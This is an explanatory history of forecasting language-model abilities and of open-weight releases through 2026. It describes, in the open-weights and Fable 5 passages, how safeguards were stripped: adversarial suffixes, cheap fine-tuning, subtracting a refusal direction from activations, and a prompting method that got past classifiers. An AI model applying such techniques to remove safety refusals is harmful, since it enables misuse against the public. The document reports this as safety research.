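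| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
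| Benefiting from chain-of-thought prompts on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

A chain-of-thought prompt contains examples that work through a problem step by step before giving the answer. With smaller models, it worked no better than an ordinary prompt. Wei and colleagues counted such techniques as emergent too, because a researcher who tried one on a small model would have concluded it was useless.

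The best example of a mistaken forecast in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" concerns WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had done no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its left-to-right design was the cause. Google's PaLM kept that design and its largest version scored above chance, so greater scale had been enough to overcome the failure.

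The scale at which an ability appears can change with a model's design, data and training. One Google team found that fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion or fewer parameters worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues expected better data and training to lower other thresholds. A table like theirs records the scale at which researchers first saw each ability, using the methods of the time.

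### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If the errors are independent,

accuracy ≈ p^L

The scaling laws suggest that p rises smoothly with size. For a five-token answer, a smooth rise in p has this effect:

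| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Suppose a model has an independent probability p of getting each token right, and an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 5 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 26, although the average number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount each time. With longer answers, the score rises more steeply as p approaches 1. For 20 tokens, the score is 1 per cent when p is 0.8, 12 per cent when it is 0.9 and 82 per cent when it is 0.99.

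Errors are not independent, as the three researchers acknowledged. When adding numbers, for example, a forgotten carry makes the next digit wrong. But the formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

Multiple-choice tests can create jumps in scores in another way. With two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.49 scores nothing, and one that gives it 0.51 scores full marks. If many questions in a test are similar, the model may pass 0.5 on all of them at about the same size. The Brier score avoids this jump by using the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, which here falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

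Small tests add to the illusion. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has an 82 per cent chance of solving none in a test of 200, in which case the graph shows it as having no ability.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested these ideas on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the tokens that would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks by many contributors, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, one that required an exact match with the right answer and one that gave a full mark for picking the right option. On tasks where Google's LaMDA had seemed to improve suddenly, the jump disappeared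 under the Brier score. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

The arithmetic results are convincing because the researchers scored the same outputs in two ways and only one produced a jump. The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence because part of it may only reflect how often BIG-bench uses those two scores.

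### What the reply left open

For many purposes only the strict score matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and a program with one wrong character may not run. That score does rise steeply with scale.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer was already improving in small models whose accuracy was no better than guessing. But they could not predict from this the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the Stanford work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

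Even a smooth trend can leave a forecast very uncertain. Suppose researchers predict that a future model will get each token right with a probability between 0.87 and 0.93. Its predicted accuracy is then between 50 and 70 per cent for a five-token answer, but between 6 and 23 per cent for a 20-token answer.

Other researchers looked for thresholds in loss instead of model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a proposal by Du and colleagues, who argued that some abilities appear only once a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and that the choice of score does not fully explain this. Models of different sizes with the same loss tend to do about equally well on tasks, so a developer who knows the threshold for an ability can use a forecast of a model's loss to predict whether it will have that ability. But nobody knows the threshold for an ability that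 no model has yet shown.

There is also some evidence of sudden changes inside models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, and found several of them changing abruptly together. Because these measures are continuous, strict scoring cannot have caused the abrupt changes. But the experiments used small models, and a sudden change inside a small model does not establish that larger models gain useful skills the same way.

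The argument continues partly because "emergent" has two meanings. One is that something inside the model changes suddenly at a certain size, and the arithmetic results count against this. The other is that nobody could have predicted the score from smaller models. The smooth curves weaken that claim but do not refute it, since researchers mostly drew them after the larger models existed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes these abilities as inherently unpredictable. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* presented the question as contested.

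### Predicting one task

OpenAI made a real forecast of this kind for GPT-4. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask for short functions in the programming language Python, and a computer checks each solution by running it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of the problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It used an approximate power law:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

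C is the training computation, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. As an invented example, suppose the left-hand side is 2.0 for a small model and falls by 20 per cent with each tenfold increase in computation. After a thousandfold increase, it is 2.0 × 0.8³ = 1.02. The typical pass rate is e raised to the power of minus the left-hand side, so it rises from 14 to 36 per cent.

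The formula gives a rise from 1 to 2 per cent the same weight as a rise from 40 to 80, so it can use small gains that an ordinary graph would hide. This fits what Schaeffer and his co-authors found about scoring. The formula works only if the smaller models solve each problem at least occasionally. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem may get worse with scale.

Most tasks are less cooperative. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined a study that had predicted task scores from loss with a formula of the form

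score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Scores on only 18 of the study's 46 tasks (39 per cent) improved smoothly enough to fit with a curve. On the other 28, as models improved, scores fell, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The results also depended on choices that might seem unimportant. Researchers compare models trained on different collections of text by measuring their loss on a third text. RedPajama seemed to produce better scores than C4 on a question-answering test when researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but worse scores when they measured it on computer code. Scores on a test of common sense rose steadily in one group's experiments but changed direction in another's, where the questions had fewer answer choices.

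Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and the models whose sizes they list had at most a billion parameters. Some of the flat lines may come from tasks too hard for models that small. This explanation does not help forecasters much, because they use scaling laws to learn about large models from small ones.

Better statistical methods have reduced forecasting errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The method also worked on families of models that the network had not seen, though it still needs a model's earlier scores to make a forecast.

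In late 2026, developers can often predict a model's score on a task when smaller models already show measurable progress on it and the test stays the same, but they cannot reliably predict scores on tasks that every existing model fails.

### Larger models that did worse

A forecaster can also be wrong about whether performance will rise or fall with scale. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered up to $100,000 for important tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) tested the 99 entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind spanning five orders of magnitude in training computation. Eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000 each, and none met the standard for a larger prize.

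The winning tasks were easy for people. The organisers traced the failures to four likely causes:

| Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The model prefers memorised text to its instructions | Asked to copy a sentence exactly, it corrects a spelling mistake |
| It imitates faulty human reasoning | It fails to conclude that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false" |
| It does an easier task instead of the real one | It ignores the word "not" in a question |
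| The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | It judges a bet by whether it paid off, not by the odds |

In the betting task, every example in the prompt described either a good bet that won or a bad bet that lost. The final question described a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. The examples fit both judging a bet by its odds and judging it by its outcome, and larger models more often judged by the outcome.

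Several of these trends later reversed. When Google tested its PaLM models on prize-winning tasks, performance on some of them fell with size, then rose in the largest model. On another task, which tested whether a model would obey an instruction to ignore later instructions, performance improved with size, then got worse. Someone who had seen only the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction in both cases.

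The contest asked people to look for failures, so its results cannot show how common those failures are. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that scale alone might not solve some tasks and that developers should think more carefully about data and training objectives. The reversals on PaLM weaken the first conclusion for some of their own examples.

### Predicting an average

Average scores across many tasks are steadier than scores on single tasks, because jumps and reversals on different tasks partly cancel out. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used the results of GPT-3's eight sizes to estimate how well a larger successor would perform. He plotted the scores against each model's loss, then used the scaling laws to work out how much computation a lower loss would require. To compare different tests, he rescaled each score so that guessing counted as 0 and the best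 achievable result as 1.

Performance improved at similar rates in most of the 11 test categories, and GPT-3 scored roughly as expected from the smaller models' results. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and a set of logic questions chosen to be difficult for language models. OpenAI's graph had shown average performance improving faster at the largest model size. Finnveden found that this was mostly because ten of the benchmarks were arithmetic tests. When he gave each category equal weight, much of the acceleration disappeared.

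He estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times as much computation, which would cost about $1 billion. If developers only scaled up the existing method, he thought 100,000 to a million times as much was more likely. He expected better software and cheaper hardware to reduce the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

Later models stayed close to his trend. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (April 2022) added Google's PaLM to the graphs, and readers remarked that it roughly continued the line. GPT-4 was also about on trend in 2023, though OpenAI had published results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. The model did better than expected on school science questions and worse on a reading test that involves arithmetic.

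DeepMind's finding that large models had been trained on too little text moved such forecasts in opposite directions. Developers could reach a given benchmark score with less computation, so Finnveden's milestones would come sooner. But the researcher Ajeya Cotra had used a different method, estimating the computation needed to train a model with a number of parameters comparable to the number of connections in the human brain. Finnveden calculated that, because each parameter now needed more text, Cotra's median estimate rose by a factor of about 300, which made human-level AI look further away.

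Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) confirmed on a wider set of models that average performance changes regularly with scale. As computation increased over five orders of magnitude, the overall performance of 36 models of 11 designs on BIG-bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-curve.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what score a developer can reach with a given pretraining budget and current methods for the later stages of training. They collected about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026 and fitted a curve near the top of the range of scores at each budget. They then tested whether a curve fitted to older models predicted the scores near the top of the range for newer ones. It did so well on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics newer models kept exceeding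 it.

They estimated that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as GPT-3, could score 54 per cent on the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems. In 2021, the best model of any size had scored 6.9 per cent on the whole set. Most of the improvement at that amount of computation must have come from better data and training, although some models may also have seen the test problems. Forecasters can use a curve based on computation to predict what the methods of its time will achieve, but not how fast those methods will improve.

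### Forecasts with a date

To say what AI will be able to do by a certain day, a forecaster also has to guess how much developers will spend and what they will invent. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned such forecasts from the platform Hypermind, which pays people for accurate predictions. He reported the results for June 2022 in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022):

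| Benchmark | Forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given ranges as well as single numbers, and the results for MATH and MMLU were in the far tails of their forecasts. Gopher had already passed the MMLU forecast by December 2021. On MATH, the forecasters had not expected a score of about 50 per cent until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that too optimistic.

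Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU. The limit does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for forecasts made without this limit. The 2022 MATH result was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

The record on MATH belonged to Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning, attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer. Google published it on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better. Luck therefore explains part of the error on that date, but not the speed of progress.

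Forecasters did better the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score had reached 69.6 per cent by June 2023. Steinhardt had made his own predictions by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each would contribute. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both well within his range. Forecasters on Metaculus, another platform, did about as well, but Hypermind's were again far too low on MMLU.

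Steinhardt also compared AI experts with "superforecasters", generalists with good forecasting records, in a separate tournament. He judged the experts to be better, but the superforecasters' median and upper estimates were for 2024, which had not yet arrived, so he used the Metaculus forecast in place of the real result. The superforecasters had initially put the upper end of their range for MATH in 2024 at 55 per cent, apparently because they had not heard of Minerva.

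Experienced forecasters were still underestimating AI progress in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026*, from the blog Planned Obsolescence, revisits predictions that its author made in mid-January for the whole year. One was about the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too low. The author also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. That prediction came into doubt by the summer, as AI proved dozens of theorems, though the author found this case harder to judge than it first seemed.

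### Abilities that a test misses

A benchmark score depends on the prompt and the marking method as well as the model. If either the prompt or the marking is poor, a model may score badly on a task it can do. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems, which raised the score of one of GPT-3's successors from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent without changing its weights.

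The extra words help because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that has to answer immediately must do all the arithmetic in a single pass through its layers. If it writes down intermediate results, it can read them back and spread the work over many passes. Wei and colleagues had suggested that a problem with many consecutive steps might require a model with more layers, but writing out the steps is a way around that limit.

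The number of examples in the prompt also affects a model's score. According to *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), most forecasting formulas predict the same score for a model regardless of how many examples it receives. The paper therefore adds prompt length as a variable alongside training computation.

A low score therefore sets a minimum for what a model can do. Testers can raise that minimum by trying many prompts, fine-tuning the model on the task, or letting it use tools, but they cannot rule out a better method. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because a developer may test a model, conclude that it cannot do something harmful, and release it before a user finds a prompt that works.

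Testing a new technique on small models first, which is cheaper, can also mislead. Chain-of-thought prompts did not help small versions of LaMDA, so a laboratory that had tried them only on those versions would have had no reason to expect them to help the large one.

### From scores to effects

Forecasting a model's effects on the world is the hardest of the four problems, and by late 2026 no formula for it has passed a test like the one OpenAI set itself with GPT-4. Finnveden tried to connect his benchmark trends to work. He guessed that a model with near-perfect scores could fairly easily take over many tasks in customer service, scheduling and research assistance, though companies might need years to switch. He did not expect it to automate most of the economy.

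One difficulty is that a benchmark usually covers only the part of a job that is easy to mark. GPT-3 could write a short news article that readers took for a real one. But a reporter also has to decide what is news, persuade people to talk, and judge whether they are telling the truth, and the newspaper is liable for mistakes. Acceptable error rates also differ between tasks, and 1 per cent may be fine for suggesting search terms but not for paying invoices.

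People also choose their own uses for a model. Players did this with AI Dungeon, and propagandists later had ChatGPT translate and write office reports. More accurate benchmark forecasts would not have predicted either use, because both depended on what people wanted from the model.

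## 2021 to 2026: Open copies, leaked weights and new restrictions

OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, so anyone else who wanted their own copy of a similar model had to train one. Volunteers began trying in 2020, and by July 2022 researchers outside the companies developing such models could download two of GPT-3's size. Over the next three years many more developers, eventually including OpenAI, published model weights. Developers restricted releases again in 2026, for models that could find and exploit software flaws.

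### Copies of GPT-3

| Model | Weights released | Months after GPT-3 | Developer | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 10 | EleutherAI | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | MIT licence, almost no conditions |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 13 | EleutherAI | 6 billion | Apache 2.0, any use |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 21 | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Apache 2.0, any use |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 24 | Meta | 175 billion | Approved researchers, non-commercial |
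| BLOOM | July 2022 | 26 | BigScience | 176 billion | Anyone, but with 13 forbidden kinds of use |

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat group that wanted to build a public GPT-3. Its founders included Connor Leahy, who had decided a year earlier not to publish his copy of GPT-2. The group first assembled and published the Pile, 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. Google lent it processors to train GPT-Neo and GPT-J. GPT-J did about as well on standard tests as the GPT-3 version closest in size. The cloud company CoreWeave provided GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B, but there were never enough to train a model with 175 billion parameters.

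In June 2021 Leahy argued that publishing the group's models would help AI safety on balance, because people who study how a model works inside need its weights, and few of them worked for a company that had any. Large companies and governments could build such models themselves, so secrecy would mostly hold back academics and independent researchers. This is a reasonable argument for publishing a model weaker than several that already exist, but it gives much less support to publishing one more capable than all the others.

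Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the largest, and Meta considered applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories. It also published the team's logbook, more than 100 pages of notes on what went wrong in training. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. Sometimes the loss shot up, and the engineers restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate. An uninterrupted run would have taken two to three weeks at the speed Meta reported for its 992 GPUs, but the actual run took about two months. Companies rarely publish this kind of information, and a laboratory planning its first large run could learn more from it than from the model's benchmark scores.

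BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers organised by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. The training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and about 30 per cent of it was English, compared with 93 per cent of the words in GPT-3's training text. Under the licence, users may not give medical advice with the model, use it in law enforcement or immigration decisions, or publish its text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on an altered copy must impose the same conditions. BigScience could sue violators, but it had no technical means of detecting violations.

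These models were about as large as GPT-3 but performed worse, so two years after its release the public still had no equal substitute. Stanford researchers compared 30 models in late 2022. On a set of MMLU exam questions, the original GPT-3 answered 42 per cent correctly, OPT-175B 32 per cent and BLOOM 30 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

### Six levels of access

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on OpenAI's release of GPT-2 and then moved to Hugging Face, set out the choices in February 2023. Solaiman arranged them along a gradient from fully closed to fully open:

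| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app for using the model | ChatGPT |
| API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
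| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J |

Releasing a model more openly makes it easier for outsiders to audit but harder for the developer to control. A developer that offers hosted, API or downloadable access also has to decide whether to admit everyone or only approved users. Solaiman found that developers had released most language models with fewer than 6 billion parameters relatively openly, while large companies had kept their stronger models closed.

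Solaiman considered approval an unreliable safeguard for downloads, since an approved user can share a password or send the weights to someone else. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company opened a hosted version. Solaiman still thought approval had some value because it makes sharing somewhat harder.

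### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but the files were already spreading directly between users' computers.

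The LLaMA leak mattered more than a leak of OPT-175B would have because LLaMA was small enough for many more people to run. Meta had trained it on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, which put the smaller versions well above DeepMind's ratio of tokens to parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and its weights take up 26 gigabytes, compared with GPT-3's 350. A week after the leak, a programmer published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Three days later, a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA it had fine-tuned to follow instructions for less than $600, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

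The leak confirmed Solaiman's warning. Meta could vet every applicant and still lose control of the model if one of them shared it, and it could not cut off access afterwards, as OpenAI could by closing an account. The licence still restrained companies and universities, which avoid openly breaching such terms, but it did not stop the anonymous users a developer would most want to exclude. In July 2023 Meta stopped approving applicants case by case and let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and use it commercially, except companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

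### For and against open weights

Supporters of open weights say that outsiders can examine these models properly. In 2023, for example, Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, a descendant of LLaMA, to compute strings of odd characters that made the model answer requests it should have refused. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The companies learned of a weakness in their products this way, but an attacker could have run the same calculation.

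Competition is another reason for open weights. A company that builds on them can change its hosting provider or run the model itself, and its supplier cannot raise the price or withdraw the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model close to the best that OpenAI then sold. Its licence allows any use, so other firms could offer it to customers at once.

Open weights also help people whose languages or countries the large companies neglect or exclude. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, has adapted open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba for Southeast Asian languages, at far lower cost than training new ones from scratch. A developer in a country that OpenAI does not serve can download an open model even if no company will sell access to one. These users still depend on the original model's developer, who decides what goes into it and whether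 to publish the next one.

Opponents of open release point out that nobody can recall weights once they are published, and that users can remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model on one GPU, for less than $200, until it refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in one test.

A year later Arditi and colleagues found that fine-tuning was not even necessary. As a chat model processes a request, each layer produces vectors of numbers. The researchers averaged these over many harmful requests, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gave a direction, r, that was associated with refusing. They then removed that direction from every vector x:

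x′ = x − (r · x) r

The term r · x measures how far x points in the direction of r, so subtracting that amount of r from x leaves x′ with nothing in that direction. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, this subtraction largely stopped refusals and did little damage to other abilities. Someone with the weights can apply the same subtraction once to the model's matrices and save the altered copy.

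Fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from closed models too. In 2023, Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. But OpenAI can screen the training examples, cancel the account and delete the fine-tuned copy.

Developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In 2025 a team from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered text relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. They could still use such information if it was in the prompt, which is a serious weakness for a model that can search the web. Filtering also suits biology better than computer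 security, because repairing programs takes much the same knowledge as attacking them.

These experiments show that users can remove safeguards cheaply, but not how much harm follows. That depends on how much open models add to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called this addition the marginal risk of open models. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most had not measured it. In one exercise, participants used a Llama 2 model without safeguards to gather information about a pandemic virus, but no comparison group tried with the web alone. The evidence was much stronger for open image generators, which people were using to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that there was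 not yet enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them.

Marginal risk is the right thing to measure for a single release. But if each developer compares its model only with the best one already public, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk, while the total increase after ten releases may be large. A developer can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit on the capabilities of the models it publishes.

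### OpenAI publishes weights again

A few days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token and fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, can run on a good laptop. Both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

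OpenAI tried to measure beforehand how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. Wallace and colleagues at the company first trained it to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as dangerous as they could in two fields. For biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. For computer security, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

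The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its threshold for "high" capability in either field. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, but did not advance much beyond them. OpenAI treated both results as reasons to publish.

This test gave OpenAI far better evidence than it had in 2019, when it mainly watched forums for signs of GPT-2 misuse. An attacker is unlikely to have OpenAI's skill or computing power, so the test may overstate what most attackers could achieve. But it covered only two kinds of harm and used the training methods and tools of mid-2025. People can download the same weights years later and apply better methods and tools. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the test and made the decision, although it had outside experts review the method.

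Open models have generally stayed months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in late 2024 and, by a different measure, at an average of three months in October 2025. Most of the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is one competitor's estimate, and it covers closed Chinese models as well as open ones. Benchmarks can also understate the gap, since a developer that is behind can train towards tests the leaders have already passed. Even at the upper end of these estimates, a company that withholds a dangerous ability has about a year before others may publish weights that offer it.

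### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access for defensive use to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It promised a public report within 90 days.

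Anthropic feared that cyberattacks would become much more frequent and destructive if such abilities spread before anyone had repaired the flaws. As evidence, it described three flaws that the model had found almost entirely by itself and that the software's maintainers had since fixed. One, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone unnoticed for 16 years in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Another, a chain of flaws in Linux, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short code computed from a text that nobody can reverse to recover the text. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April.

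Simon Willison, an independent developer, supported the decision the same day in a post titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The arrangement also had commercial advantages because it introduced a very expensive model to some of the largest companies in the world.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, disclosing and patching them was now the slow part of the work. The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It wrote that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which it had not yet developed. To its knowledge, no one else had either.

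A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic made such a release, offering one new model in two forms. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Claude Fable 5, available to everyone, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help an attacker. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners.

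No classifier perfectly separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, so a developer has to choose which mistakes to accept. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifier to block many probably innocent requests, such as some ordinary debugging, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The company said it had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. That may explain the speed, but it is hard to reconcile with what the company had written a week earlier.

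### The order of 12 June

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5 went on sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

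The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards with a prompting method, and the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same task on eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration. The eight included Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that had published the weights of earlier Kimi models.

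By the standard of marginal risk, that test counts strongly against the order, because attackers could get elsewhere everything they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn. But the test comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had stopped, and it covers only the one technique in the report. The government may also have worried that the same technique would work for more dangerous requests. Anthropic replied that testers had found no "universal" method, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but conceded that someone would probably find one eventually.

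The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming work. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. No formal requirement was imposed, but Anthropic committed to giving officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards.

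The two-part arrangement has continued. According to Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Mythos and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Security teams and life scientists apply for Mythos, the less restricted form, which now starts at $8 per million input tokens. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and since October it has sorted security customers into three tiers of access. This arrangement is close to the structured access that Shevlane proposed in 2022, but it is hard to place on Solaiman's gradient because the same model is now at two points on it.

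### The request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI also held back a model. The Information first reported the news in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model Over Security Concerns* (2026), published on 25 June according to Cybersecurity News' *OpenAI Reportedly Delays ChatGPT 5.6 Release Following Trump Administration Request* (2026). Citing people familiar with the matter, The Information reported that Altman had told staff the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a small group of partners first. Altman wrote in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026), the request grew out of talks with the two White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology policy.

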